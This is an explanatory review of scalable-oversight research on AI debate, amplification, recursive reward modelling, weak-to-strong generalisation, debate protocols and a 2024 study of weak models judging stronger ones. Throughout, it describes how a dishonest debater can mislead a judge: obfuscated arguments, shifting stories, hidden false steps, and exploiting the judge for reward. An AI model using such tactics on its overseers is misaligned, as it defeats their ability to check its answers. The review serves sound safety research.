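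Training powerful systems to be convincing also sounds a lot like training them to deceive. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this but think the obvious remedy, rewarding both debaters whenever both seem honest, would make matters worse, because the two could settle on the same false story and neither would gain by exposing it. Competition gives one of them a reason to speak up, though it may also give both a reason to manipulate the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained debaters at Google DeepMind and concluded that debaters will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The researchers limited critiques to at most 150 words, which kept the game balanced but left the critic less space to explain subtle errors.

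### Three other ways to supervise stronger systems

Debate is one of several proposals for the same problem. Another, iterated amplification, also breaks a hard question into easier ones, but it has no opponents. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how a person facing a question too hard to answer alone asks several copies of the current AI system to answer subquestions, then combines their replies. For example, to find the largest risks in a hundred-page design document, the person might ask about the risks in each chapter. Developers then train the system to give the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved system help the person with harder questions, and the process repeats.

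The method is attractive because independent copies of the AI answer the subquestions, and none of them has a position on the main question to defend. It may also need relatively little human work. Christiano and colleagues tested it on five toy tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. It learned from tens of thousands of examples of how to divide up the problems, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of solved problems. However, a hand-written program did the dividing, so the experiments did not test whether people can divide up realistic problems.

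Leike, Krueger and colleagues developed recursive reward modelling at DeepMind, Google DeepMind's predecessor, as part of a wider research plan in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes a chain in which developers train the first agent on human feedback alone and use each trained agent to help give feedback to the next. To train an agent that designs bridges, for example, developers might first train one helper to check load calculations and another to estimate costs. An engineer would then use both helpers to rate each design. The case for this method is that it extends reward modelling, which developers already use, and that the person only has to judge a result. But Shah and colleagues see deciding which simpler tasks to train the helpers on as its main difficulty. In 2025 Jain and colleagues noted that nobody had yet evaluated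 either recursive reward modelling or iterated amplification on realistic tasks.

In weak-to-strong generalisation, developers train a strong model on the flawed labels of a weaker supervisor and hope that it becomes more accurate than the supervisor. This can work because a strong model may have learned how to do a task during pretraining, so the labels only need to show it which task the developers have in mind. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where the effect was stronger when the training gave more weight to the model's own predictions. If this worked reliably, developers would not need people to follow complicated arguments.

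The strong model may learn its supervisor's mistakes along with the task. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the strong model's error and finds that they depend mainly on the quality of the weak supervisor and on the training objective. Training for too long makes the strong model fit the supervisor's errors. Better labels would therefore help here too, and debate is one possible source.

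### Why the company concentrates on debate

Shah and colleagues chose debate partly because researchers can study its theory before superhuman AI exists. They can examine on paper whether a clever liar could beat an honest debater under a given set of rules, and change the rules if so. Weak-to-strong generalisation has no comparable theory, so researchers would mostly have to train models and see what happens.

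The other reason Google DeepMind favours debate is that researchers can now test it on problems that resemble the one it is eventually meant to solve. In 2018 Irving and colleagues had to test debate between AI systems with image pixels because language models could not yet hold a serious argument. Today's models can, and they already produce answers that non-experts struggle to check.

These reasons make a stronger case against weak-to-strong generalisation than against iterated amplification. Complexity theorists can define PSPACE through games between opponents or through recursion, in which a procedure repeatedly calls itself on smaller problems. Irving and colleagues point out that debate matches the game definition and amplification matches the recursive one, so they expect the two methods to have similar power in theory. Shah and colleagues say that amplification and recursive reward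 modelling resemble debate in many ways.

Debate adds a strong opponent who chooses the questions. In basic amplification, a person, or a model imitating one, has to think of the subquestions, and perhaps nobody would know what to ask about a sufficiently advanced answer. A debater trained to find the answer's weak point can ask about it for them. This can also shorten the process. In a debate about the best holiday destination, one side names a place and the other names a better one if it can. Amplification needs rounds of comparisons, and the number of rounds grows with the number of destinations. Irving and colleagues note that amplification could gain the same advantage if developers trained the questioner as an adversary, which would make it more like debate.

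The critic that helps the judge is the same model as the system being trained, so the two improve together. Kenton and colleagues think this also gives debate a better chance of continuing to work as models improve than fixes such as continually updating the reward model. But the judge does not improve, and a better critic is also better at misleading it. Shah and colleagues warn that debate cannot achieve the purpose of amplified oversight if an honest debater cannot efficiently counter arguments made in bad faith.

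## How a dishonest debater can win, and the protocols designed to prevent it

In the original theory of debate, an honest debater can refute any lie because it has unlimited computing power. Real models have limits, and a dishonest debater can exploit them. It can make the truth require too much computation to defend, change its story depending on which part the opponent attacks, or hide a false step where neither side can find it. Researchers have proposed a change to the protocol to counter each of these tactics.

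### Making the truth affordable to defend

Debate's PSPACE result covers problems that may take an exponential number of steps to solve. A problem with 100 yes-or-no choices has about 10³⁰ combinations, and an honest debater that had to check them all would never finish. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, all then at Google DeepMind, prove results about debate protocols for tasks that take only polynomial time. They call these protocols doubly efficient because the honest debater does little more work than the task requires, and the judge does far less. The honest debater can win even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

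A task in this model is a list of instructions, some of which call for human judgement. The researchers represent that judgement as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it reached the answers. A debater's questions to the oracle represent a model predicting what people would say, while a real person answers the judge's questions, so only the judge's questions take up human time.

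The oracle is also the reason for having two debaters. Complexity theorists know how a single untrusted system can prove its claims to a much weaker checker, but their methods work only when the task is in explicit mathematical form. The main theorems behind those methods fail when the task includes a black box such as the oracle. Adding a second debater to challenge the first makes efficient checking possible again.

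Suppose the instructions take *T* steps and *S* units of memory. In the first protocol, the honest debater takes on the order of *T* log *T* steps, the judge takes on the order of *S* log *T*, and the number of human judgements stays constant as *T* grows. The protocol works like the invoice debate, with the state of the computation at the halfway point in place of a subtotal. The debaters need about 20 halvings to narrow a million-step task to a single step.

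People often disagree, so a second theorem treats each human answer as random. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and asks for a review of the published studies that leaves out any with clear methodological flaws. One debater carries out the review, excludes a particular study, and estimates that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. The opponent can stop the debate there. Human raters then judge only whether that study has a clear flaw, and are not asked about caffeine. If the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters, the first debater wins. Otherwise, the opponent wins.

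The judge needs on the order of *K*² human judgements, where *K* measures how strongly the final result depends on the human answers. If no answer's probability shifts by more than one percentage point, the result's probability shifts by less than *K* points. The method saves little once *K*² reaches the number of steps in the task, which means a *K* of 1,000 for a million steps. The protocol accepts true claims at least 60% of the time and false ones at most 40%, and repeating the debate widens that gap.

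The theorem shows that human effort need not grow with the task, but the constant number of judgements may still be too large to be practical. Even with *K* = 1, the protocol as written has the judge draw about 20 million samples of the disputed judgement. The researchers chose their constants for a proof, and their machine-checked version of the proof uses different ones.

The theorem also treats the human answers as the standard of correctness. It allows for disagreement between people, but if most raters share a mistake about what counts as a methodological flaw, the debate will reproduce it. The researchers leave open whether debate could work with an oracle that gives wrong answers to some questions. They support the protocols with proofs and worked examples, and report no experiments with language models.

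### Holding a debater to one story

A debater can also win by giving different accounts of the same claim. Suppose it says there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It splits the claim in two: three primes between 0 and 5, and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent disputes the first part, or 5 and 7 if the opponent disputes the second. Either list looks correct, and the judge sees only one, so the judge can't see that 5 was counted twice. The opponent could ask what "between" means before the claim is split, but in a long argument it could not clear up every ambiguity in advance.

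To prevent this, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues introduced cross-examination in *Writeup*, a report on work at OpenAI in late 2019. The opponent asks a question of a separate copy of the debater that has not seen the debate so far, and quotes its answer to the judge. In this example, the opponent could ask one copy whether the range from 0 to 5 includes 5, and another copy whether the range from 5 to 10 does. If both answers are yes, the debater has counted 5 twice. If either answer is no, one of the debater's two counts is wrong. This is easy to set up with language models because developers can run a second copy or delete the earlier messages from the model's context.

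Cross-examination raises the complexity class that debate covers from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP is the exponential version of NP, in which both the solution and the time needed to check it may be exponentially long. It contains PSPACE, and most computer scientists think it is larger.

A map-colouring example shows where the extra power comes from. A short rule describes a map with 2¹⁰⁰ regions, and a debater claims that three colours are enough to colour it so that no two neighbouring regions match. Nobody could write down the full colouring. In an ordinary debate, the opponent names two neighbouring regions, and the debater can make up two different colours for them even if no valid colouring exists.

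Under cross-examination, the opponent asks one copy of the debater for the colour of the first region and another copy for the colour of the second. Neither copy knows what the other was asked, so they can be sure of giving consistent answers only if both follow the same fixed colouring of the whole map. If no valid colouring exists, that colouring must give two neighbouring regions the same colour. The opponent can name those two regions, and the judge only has to compare their colours. The debater's answers therefore act like an exponentially long document that the judge can check at any point without anyone having to write it out.

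The NEXP result again requires a debater with unlimited computing power, since the opponent has to find the matching pair among 2¹⁰⁰ regions. In the polynomial-time setting of the 2023 paper, cross-examination has a more modest benefit, which is that the judge's time depends on the length of a single question to the oracle instead of the memory the whole task needs. The first debater writes out every step of the computation, the opponent names the step it disputes, and the judge checks only that step.

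*Debate is efficient with your time* uses the same method to limit how much the judge reads. Suppose a logic circuit with *m* gates could decide who won the debate. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's position, its stated output and its two inputs, which comes to log₂ *m* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The paper suggests around 20 bits for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That estimate is too low if the circuit is much larger than the input. If *m* is the cube of the input length, the judge reads about 63 bits, which is still very little.

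No protocol could do much better, because the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits to decide any problem whose answer depends on all *n* bits of the input. These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never misreads a bit. The paper lists as an open question whether debates between real language models follow the same pattern.

### One false step among a thousand

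Cross-examination catches a debater that contradicts itself, but a false argument can be consistent. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates in which people played both the debaters and the judge. They changed the rules to fix several problems, but found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which a dishonest debater could often build.

Suppose a debater supports a false conclusion with 1,000 sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The opponent can challenge only one. If it picks at random, it finds the error in one debate out of 1,000 on average, and the dishonest debater wins the rest. Training on those results would teach the model to argue this way. The judge cannot simply believe an opponent who says there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

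Prime numbers again provide an example. If someone multiplies two very large primes, a computer can quickly establish that the product is not prime, but no known method can efficiently find the two factors. (RSA encryption depends on this.) A dishonest debater can claim that the product is prime, divide the numbers below it into ranges, and say that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can run the quick test and see that the claim is false. But to win, the opponent must choose the range that does contain a factor, then the right part of that range, and so on, which would require factoring the product.

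Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by requiring the first debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, instead of letting the debaters break the question down as they go. For a large piece of software, the debater would have to document every part so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the full argument can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system can reach the answer by a short route itself. Debaters could use the short route as a guide and expand only the disputed parts, but then a dishonest debater can obfuscate again.

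### How prover-estimator debate works

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the short route and change what the opponent has to do. The opponent no longer has to find the false sub-claim. It only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. One debater, the prover, answers the question and defends its answer, and the other, the estimator, supplies the probabilities. The debate has seven steps:

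1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small reward if it matches its own answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right.
3. The prover breaks the current claim into *q* sub-claims.
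4. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
5. A random draw from those probabilities marks each sub-claim true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the current claim would then be true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it named, and loses if the result differs in the other direction.
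6. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 5 on it.
7. After *d* rounds, the prover again says which way the estimator is wrong, and a person judges the claim that is left. The prover's final reward depends on the gap between that verdict and the estimator's probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Step 5 checks whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover says this is too high and splits the claim into two sub-claims that must both be true. If the estimator gives each sub-claim an independent 90% chance, the original claim now has an 81% chance. The prover gains nine percentage points on average, multiplied by the weight for that round. If it had said 90% was too low, it would have lost the same amount.

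Suppose a debate under this protocol has one false sub-claim among 1,000, which the prover reaches by splitting a claim into ten parts three times. Suppose also that the estimator's only information is that the main claim is false. In the first round, the estimator gives each of the ten sub-claims a 10% chance of being the only false one, and so a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one to split. The estimator divides that sub-claim's 10% chance of being false equally among its ten parts, 1% each, and in the last round divides 1% the same way, 0.1% each. Its probabilities agree from round to round, so the consistency checks earn the prover nothing on average.

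A person then judges the final sub-claim, which the estimator rated 99.9% likely to be true. If the prover says this probability is too low, it gains 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other, for an average gain of zero. The prover would have scored higher by answering truthfully at the start, so training discourages the lie even though neither side ever finds the false sub-claim.

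### Why the argument has to be stable

The estimator could use the same tactic against an honest prover. Even if all 1,000 sub-claims are true, the estimator can insist that one is false and that nobody knows which. The honest prover can expose only the 0.1% of doubt on the sub-claim it picks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about the sub-claims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

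They measure this with a number ρ. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. If a conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims to be true, 1% doubt about each can add up to 10% doubt about the conclusion, so ρ is 10. The paper contrasts this with the claim that most published studies support a certain drug, when two-thirds of them do. An estimator would need to put 25% doubt on each supporting study to make the majority certain to flip, so ρ is 4.

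The protocol's rewards grow by a factor of ρ in each round. If the estimator starts with a false probability, it either keeps it until the human verdict exposes the error or moves towards the truth earlier and fails a consistency check. Because later rewards are larger, the honest prover then recovers whatever it had lost.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest prover with a stable argument, and the ability to answer every sub-claim in it, earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does. Against any prover, some efficient estimator can hold the average reward to at most

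Pr(the prover's answer is correct) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. Frequent lying therefore costs the prover. With three rounds and ρ = 4, an honest prover with a stable argument earns at least 1/256, or about 0.004. In the example where all 1,000 sub-claims had to be true, the estimator could hold an honest prover to 0.001.

The second guarantee does not depend on stability, so the protocol makes the safer kind of error. It rejects some true claims whose arguments are too delicate, but it doesn't reward false ones. Developers could also tell from a low average reward that training had failed. The protocol is little help with a mathematical proof, where one wrong step ruins the conclusion. The researchers suggest that debaters could write mathematical sub-claims as proofs that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for less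 exact evidence.

Stability also makes training faster. If an opponent picks at random from ten sub-claims in each of three rounds, developers would expect to run about 1,000 (10³) debates before one exposed the lie. Under the new protocol, the number is on the order of ρ³, which is 64 when ρ is 4.

### What the proof leaves open

An earlier preprint defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the proof of the main theorem fail. Chen, Li and Xun found the mistake, fixed it by using the overall probability of each sub-claim, and became co-authors of the version dated July 2026.

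In the corrected theorem, the estimator's computation grows with 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims but more than a billion for ten. Under a related theorem, when training settles into equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε. To guarantee 95% accuracy (ε = 0.01) with three rounds and ρ = 4, the prover must be able to answer every sub-claim on all but about one question in 25,600, and its arguments must be stable equally often.

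The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities against the true answers, but they note that this procedure cannot be run in practice because finding those answers would take exponential computation. Ordinary training would have to find a similar estimator another way. For this training, they recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always faces an opponent that has adapted to it.

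A human judges only at the last step, and the theorem assumes the verdict is correct. The researchers name systematic human error as a problem for future protocols. They report no experiments but suggest how developers could try the method, for example by using a language model's probabilities for the words "true" and "false" as the estimator's numbers.

### Checking without an opponent

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate relies on two models having equal abilities and proper incentives to argue, and on at least one of them telling the truth. They look instead for protocols in which a single untrusted model proves its answer to a weak checker, even when the task includes human judgement. They cite a 2025 proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol can work for every task. The proof rests on tasks where the result depends on every human answer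 being right, so the checker would have to verify all of them.

Chen and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the task is robust, meaning that its result stays the same even if up to a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. In one of their protocols, the model first completes the task and sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of every question and answer. This commits the model to one set of answers before it learns which ones the checker will inspect, much as cross-examination ties a debater to one story. The model then proves that these answers lead to its result, and the checker compares 2/ε randomly chosen answers with real human judgements.

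If ε is 1%, the checker needs 200 judgements, however long the task is. When more than 1% of the recorded answers are wrong, 200 random checks miss all of them at most about 13% of the time. The method saves no work on the argument with one fatal error in 1,000 sub-claims, because ε would have to be below 0.1%. The checker would then need more than 2,000 checks, while verifying every sub-claim would take only 1,000.

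Robustness resembles stability, since both rule out conclusions that depend on a few answers. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgement, which is error-prone anyway, and suggest that developers could make tasks more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would not help if those people shared a bias. The checker must also have instructions for the task, even if it cannot carry them out. The researchers leave open how to handle tasks that people don't know how to do, and they don't test their protocols in practice.

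Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that the proofs for both doubly-efficient debate and the single-model protocols treat human judgements as correct by definition. In their model, a person questions one AI system about a claim and can make mistakes while checking its replies. The person accepts the claim after enough successful checks and rejects it after a single failure. If developers can say how often a check passes a false claim and how often people carry it out wrongly, their theorem gives an upper limit on the chance of ever accepting a false claim.

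More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but they also reject more true ones. Suppose a true claim has a 98% chance of passing each check, because the person occasionally makes a mistake or the AI system gives an inadequate reply. It passes all the checks about 90% of the time if there are five, but only about 67% of the time if there are 20. Tired reviewers may also make more mistakes as they go on.

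Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on difficult exam questions, with a second language model in place of the person. The answers that this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for some pairs of models but not all. Without human participants, the simulations could not measure the human error rates on which the guarantee depends.

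## The 2024 study of weak models judging stronger ones

The proofs about debate assume skilful debaters and a judge who makes no mistakes, so experiments are needed to find out whether an ordinary judge gets better answers by listening to ordinary models argue. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested this at Google DeepMind on nine sets of questions, using language models weaker than the debaters as judges. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge questions it. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was little or no better than having the judge answer alone.

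### Why a weak model plays the part of a person

The ideal experiment would have people judge a system far more capable than themselves. No such system existed in 2024, and if one had, the researchers might have had no way to know which of its answers were right. Kenton and colleagues therefore used a strong model of the time in place of the superhuman system and a weaker model in place of the person. The questions had known answers, so the researchers could check the weaker model's verdicts.

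The study uses a simplified form of "sandwiching", which Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues formalised in 2022. In sandwiching, non-experts try to match experts' answers with the help of a model whose ability lies between theirs and the experts'. Kenton and colleagues replaced the experts with an answer key and the non-experts with weak models, which made the experiment cheaper and faster to repeat. It took about five million calls to language models, a number that would have been hard to match with human judges.

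Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, played the debaters and consultants in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model from Google), OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. When Gemini 1.5 Pro judges, there is no capability gap, so that case serves mainly as a comparison. All these models date from 2024 or earlier and are several generations behind those of 2026.

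### Tasks with and without a hidden text

Most earlier experiments with debating language models used a single reading test, QuALITY. The debaters can read a story but the judge can't, a setup called information asymmetry. The judge sees only what the debaters say and the passages they quote, and software checks that each quotation appears in the story.

Withholding the document gives researchers precise control over what the judge lacks, but people will probably also trail future AI systems in reasoning and knowledge, and reading a document would not fix that. QuALITY may also be a poor test of whether arguments help judges. Kenton and colleagues point out that in an earlier study by Khan and colleagues (2024), judges who saw only the verified quotations did better than judges who also saw the arguments, so debate may have helped there mostly by giving judges evidence.

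The 2024 study therefore covered three types of task:

- **Extractive tasks** hide a text from the judge. They were QuALITY, yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles (BoolQ), and very hard science questions (GPQA) for which the debaters had an expert's explanation of the correct answer.
- **Closed tasks** have no hidden text. They were GPQA again without the explanation, general exam questions (MMLU), school mathematics with answers written as short programs (GSM8KQA), logic puzzles (PrOntoQA), and questions that tend to draw out common falsehoods (TruthfulQA).
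- **The multimodal task**, MMMU, has college-level questions with images that both sides can see. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could process images, so it was the only judge.

The researchers took 128 questions from each of the nine sets, or 1,152 in all. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, so a judge who guessed would score 50%.

### The rules

The simplest protocol was direct answering, in which the judge chose an answer without help. On extractive tasks the researchers ran it twice, with and without the hidden article. The other protocols worked as follows:

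- **Consultancy:** The researchers assign the consultant an answer. It argues for that answer over three rounds while the judge asks questions, and then the judge decides. Every question runs twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one.
- **Debate:** Two copies of the same model defend opposite answers for three rounds. Both write at the same time, so neither sees the other's latest argument until the next round. The judge reads the transcript and decides, but asks no questions.
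- **Open consultancy:** The consultant argues for the answer it would have given itself.
- **Open debate:** One debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it would have given itself, and the other has to oppose it.

Each turn had a limit of 150 words. The models could reason privately before writing, and the judge saw only the finished argument. For the open protocols, Kenton and colleagues reused existing transcripts. They asked the strong model each question directly, then selected the transcripts where it had been assigned the answer it gave.

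### One question under both protocols

One BoolQ question is whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. The correct answer is no. According to the hidden article, the common bile duct forms where the common hepatic duct and the cystic duct join.

In the debate printed in the paper, the debater assigned "true" quotes this sentence and argues that the cystic duct is part of the common bile duct, and so is the same thing. The debater assigned "false" quotes it too, but argues that it describes separate structures. A judge who knows no anatomy can compare these two readings. The software marked the first debater's quotation as unverified because the debater had replaced a few words with an ellipsis, although the rest was accurate.

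In the second round, each debater is told to list the biggest flaws in its opponent's argument, and in the third, to answer the criticisms it has received.

Under consultancy, the judge would hear from only one of these debaters. If that debater was assigned "true", the judge would have to notice for itself that being part of something is different from being the same as it. It could ask about this only if it had already thought of the objection.

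A judge can sometimes find the right answer by asking good questions. The paper also prints a consultancy in which the consultant has to argue that an AI system first beat a professional Go player in 1996, when the correct answer is 2016. The judge asks for the name of the program, the name of the player and a source. The consultant replies that the details may be in less accessible archives, and names a 1990s program called Handtalk but no player. The judge points out that the consultant has changed its claim, asks again, gets another vague reply, and chooses 2016. However, the judge in this example was Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the consultant, so the conversation doesn't show that a weaker judge would have asked such good questions.

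### Debate against consultancy and direct answering

The paper charts judge accuracy with 95% confidence intervals but has no table of the values, so the only exact results are the comparisons and p-values in the text. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the protocols were equally good. The researchers counted anything below 0.05 as significant.) Based on the number of questions, the interval for a judge that is right 80% of the time would be roughly ±7 percentage points on one task, ±4 on the 384 extractive questions and ±3 on the 640 closed ones, so the study could easily have missed a benefit of one or two points.

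Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy on both extractive and closed tasks. The result is less clear on the multimodal task. The main text says consultancy was significantly worse than the other protocols, but an appendix says the test did not give a low p-value for debate against consultancy.

The comparison with direct answering depended on the task and the judge:

| Judge | Extractive tasks: debate compared with answering without the article | Closed tasks: debate compared with answering directly |
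|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the multimodal task, the difference between debate and direct answering was not significant (p = 0.11).

On extractive tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article. Debate recovered only some of the information that the researchers had hidden from the judges, but it would still be useful for a document too long for anyone to read, such as a legal contract of several thousand pages.

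On closed tasks, Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the two judges of intermediate strength, because they think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to get much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. This is reasonable, but debate significantly helped only one of those two judges. Even that result could be due to chance. If debate made no difference to any of the four judges, the chance that at least one of four independent tests would give a p-value below 0.05 is about 19%. Kenton and colleagues conclude that there was "either small or no benefit".

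Kenton and colleagues also varied the set-up. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect, so the judges seem to have learned about as much from the two opening statements as from the whole exchange. This counts somewhat against debate, which in theory gets its power from the replies. The researchers call the result a mildly negative sign but suggest that trained debaters might make better use of the later rounds.

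In the main experiments, the debating model wrote four versions of each argument and chose the most persuasive one, which is a rough substitute for training a model to win. This did not noticeably improve the judges' accuracy. Giving the judges six worked examples also made little difference. Asking them to reason step by step before deciding either had no significant effect or made them less accurate, perhaps because the weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning and ignored better reasoning in the transcript.

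### When the AI chooses which answer to defend

The open protocols let the AI choose which answer to defend, as a deployed system would. This is more realistic than assigning it the wrong answer to half its questions. The danger is that a deployed system would sometimes choose a wrong answer by mistake and persuade the judge anyway, and training would then reinforce the error.

The model chose the correct answer to 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of multimodal ones. In open consultancy, the consultant was about equally convincing to the judge whether its choice was right or wrong, so the judge's accuracy was high when the consultant was right and low when it was wrong. In open debate, the judge did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, but much better when it was wrong.

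These effects can cancel out in the overall accuracy. Suppose an AI answers 84 of 100 closed questions correctly. A judge that always accepts its answer scores 84%. A second judge, which also sees an opponent's arguments, accepts 76 of the right answers and rejects 8 of the 16 wrong ones, so it also scores 84%. In training, the first judge would reward all 16 wrong answers, while the second would reward only 8 of them but also penalise 8 right answers.

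The results for overall accuracy were less favourable to debate. On extractive tasks, judges were more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On closed and multimodal tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, but weaker judges did worse with debate on closed tasks. So the case for open debate depends on wrongly accepted answers doing more damage than wrongly rejected ones. Kenton and colleagues suggest that noticing when the stronger model is wrong may matter most for training.

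That part of the comparison also relies on the fewest questions. At the reported rates, the model was wrong on only about 46 extractive, 102 closed and 37 multimodal questions.

Judges found it harder to reject a wrong answer that the AI consultant had chosen than one the researchers had assigned to it. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the consultant's own mistakes are on harder questions. An assigned wrong answer can be to an easy question, where even a weak judge can spot the error. Experiments that assign wrong answers may therefore underestimate how often a judge will accept an AI system's own mistakes.

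### Whether better debaters lead to better verdicts

To test whether judges do better as debaters improve, Kenton and colleagues held one-round debates between five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with and without the selection from four drafts. They sampled 512 pairings, had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge them, and gave each debater an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. In the version they used, a debater with score E₁ should beat one with score E₂ with probability

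1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/500)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 61% of the time, and a lead of 500 points about 91%. The score measures how persuasive a debater is, whether or not its answer is right.

On extractive tasks, more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, although the effect was smaller than in earlier experiments on QuALITY. On closed tasks, both the debaters' scores and the judge's accuracy varied less. This may be because the judge could use its own knowledge on closed tasks but depended on the debaters for facts on extractive ones.

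All five debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, which fits the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie. For that hope to hold as models improve, this advantage should at least not shrink. It grew slightly with debater skill on extractive tasks and showed no clear trend on closed ones. Five models of such different quality are limited evidence of how debaters much better than these would behave. The main judge was also at least as capable as every debater, so this part of the study did not mainly test weak judges, although results with Gemini 1.0 Pro as the judge were broadly similar.

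### Why beating consultancy shows little

Suppose a judge can answer 75% of questions correctly without help. If a consultant is so persuasive that the judge always believes it, the judge's accuracy falls to 50%, because the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A debate that left the judge at 70% would beat consultancy by 20 percentage points but still leave the judge less accurate than it was without help. Something like this happened on closed tasks, where Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with debate than with consultancy, and better still with no help.

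Consultancy also gets worse as AI improves. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of ways to stop people from trusting AI advice too readily, describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. A growing lead for debate could therefore be due entirely to consultancy getting worse. According to *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), most debate experiments have broadly followed this design, comparing the judge's accuracy after a debate with its accuracy after hearing a consultant who has a randomly assigned answer and no opponent.

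The study's instructions may have widened the difference between consultancy and debate. The consultants' instructions included a line making winning the main objective, "not absolute honesty". The debaters' instructions had no such line, so a consultant arguing for a false answer had more explicit permission to mislead than a debater doing the same. The researchers did not test whether this changed the results.

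Kenton and colleagues meant the harsh version of consultancy to represent a worst case of ordinary training from human feedback, in which raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept a deployed model's answer is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy. They add that in earlier consultancies with human participants, many of the judge's mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent could help by revealing that evidence. Still, open consultancy represents everyday use of AI better than the assigned version, and debate's advantage over it was limited to catching mistakes.

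### Whether the judges let debate down

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the comparison with direct answering was unfair to debate. Developers fine-tune models to answer questions and choose fine-tuning methods partly by how well the resulting models answer test questions. Judging an argument between two AI systems is less familiar to the models, so some training in it might raise their accuracy after a debate without raising their accuracy on direct questions.

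The study did not train any judges, but its analysis of errors gives this idea some support. The researchers read 24 debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had reached the wrong verdict. Twelve were about PrOntoQA's logic puzzles, and the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use the information. A better judge might have recognised the right answer in these cases.

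The other 12 debates, about TruthfulQA, suggest that training judges would not be enough. In six, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater found a reading that suited its answer. The honest debater argued poorly in two, and one could not be settled without outside information. In the remaining three, the judge was inattentive twice and reasoned badly once.

### How well a weak model represents a person

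The experiment relies on the assumption that the gap between Gemma 7B or GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro resembles the gap between people and a future system. But a weak model may struggle with different things than a person would. When Kenton and colleagues added six worked examples to Gemma 7B's instructions, it failed to give usable answers in debates on three of the tasks, probably because the text had become too long. A person might find a long transcript tiring but would still know how to pick one of two answers.

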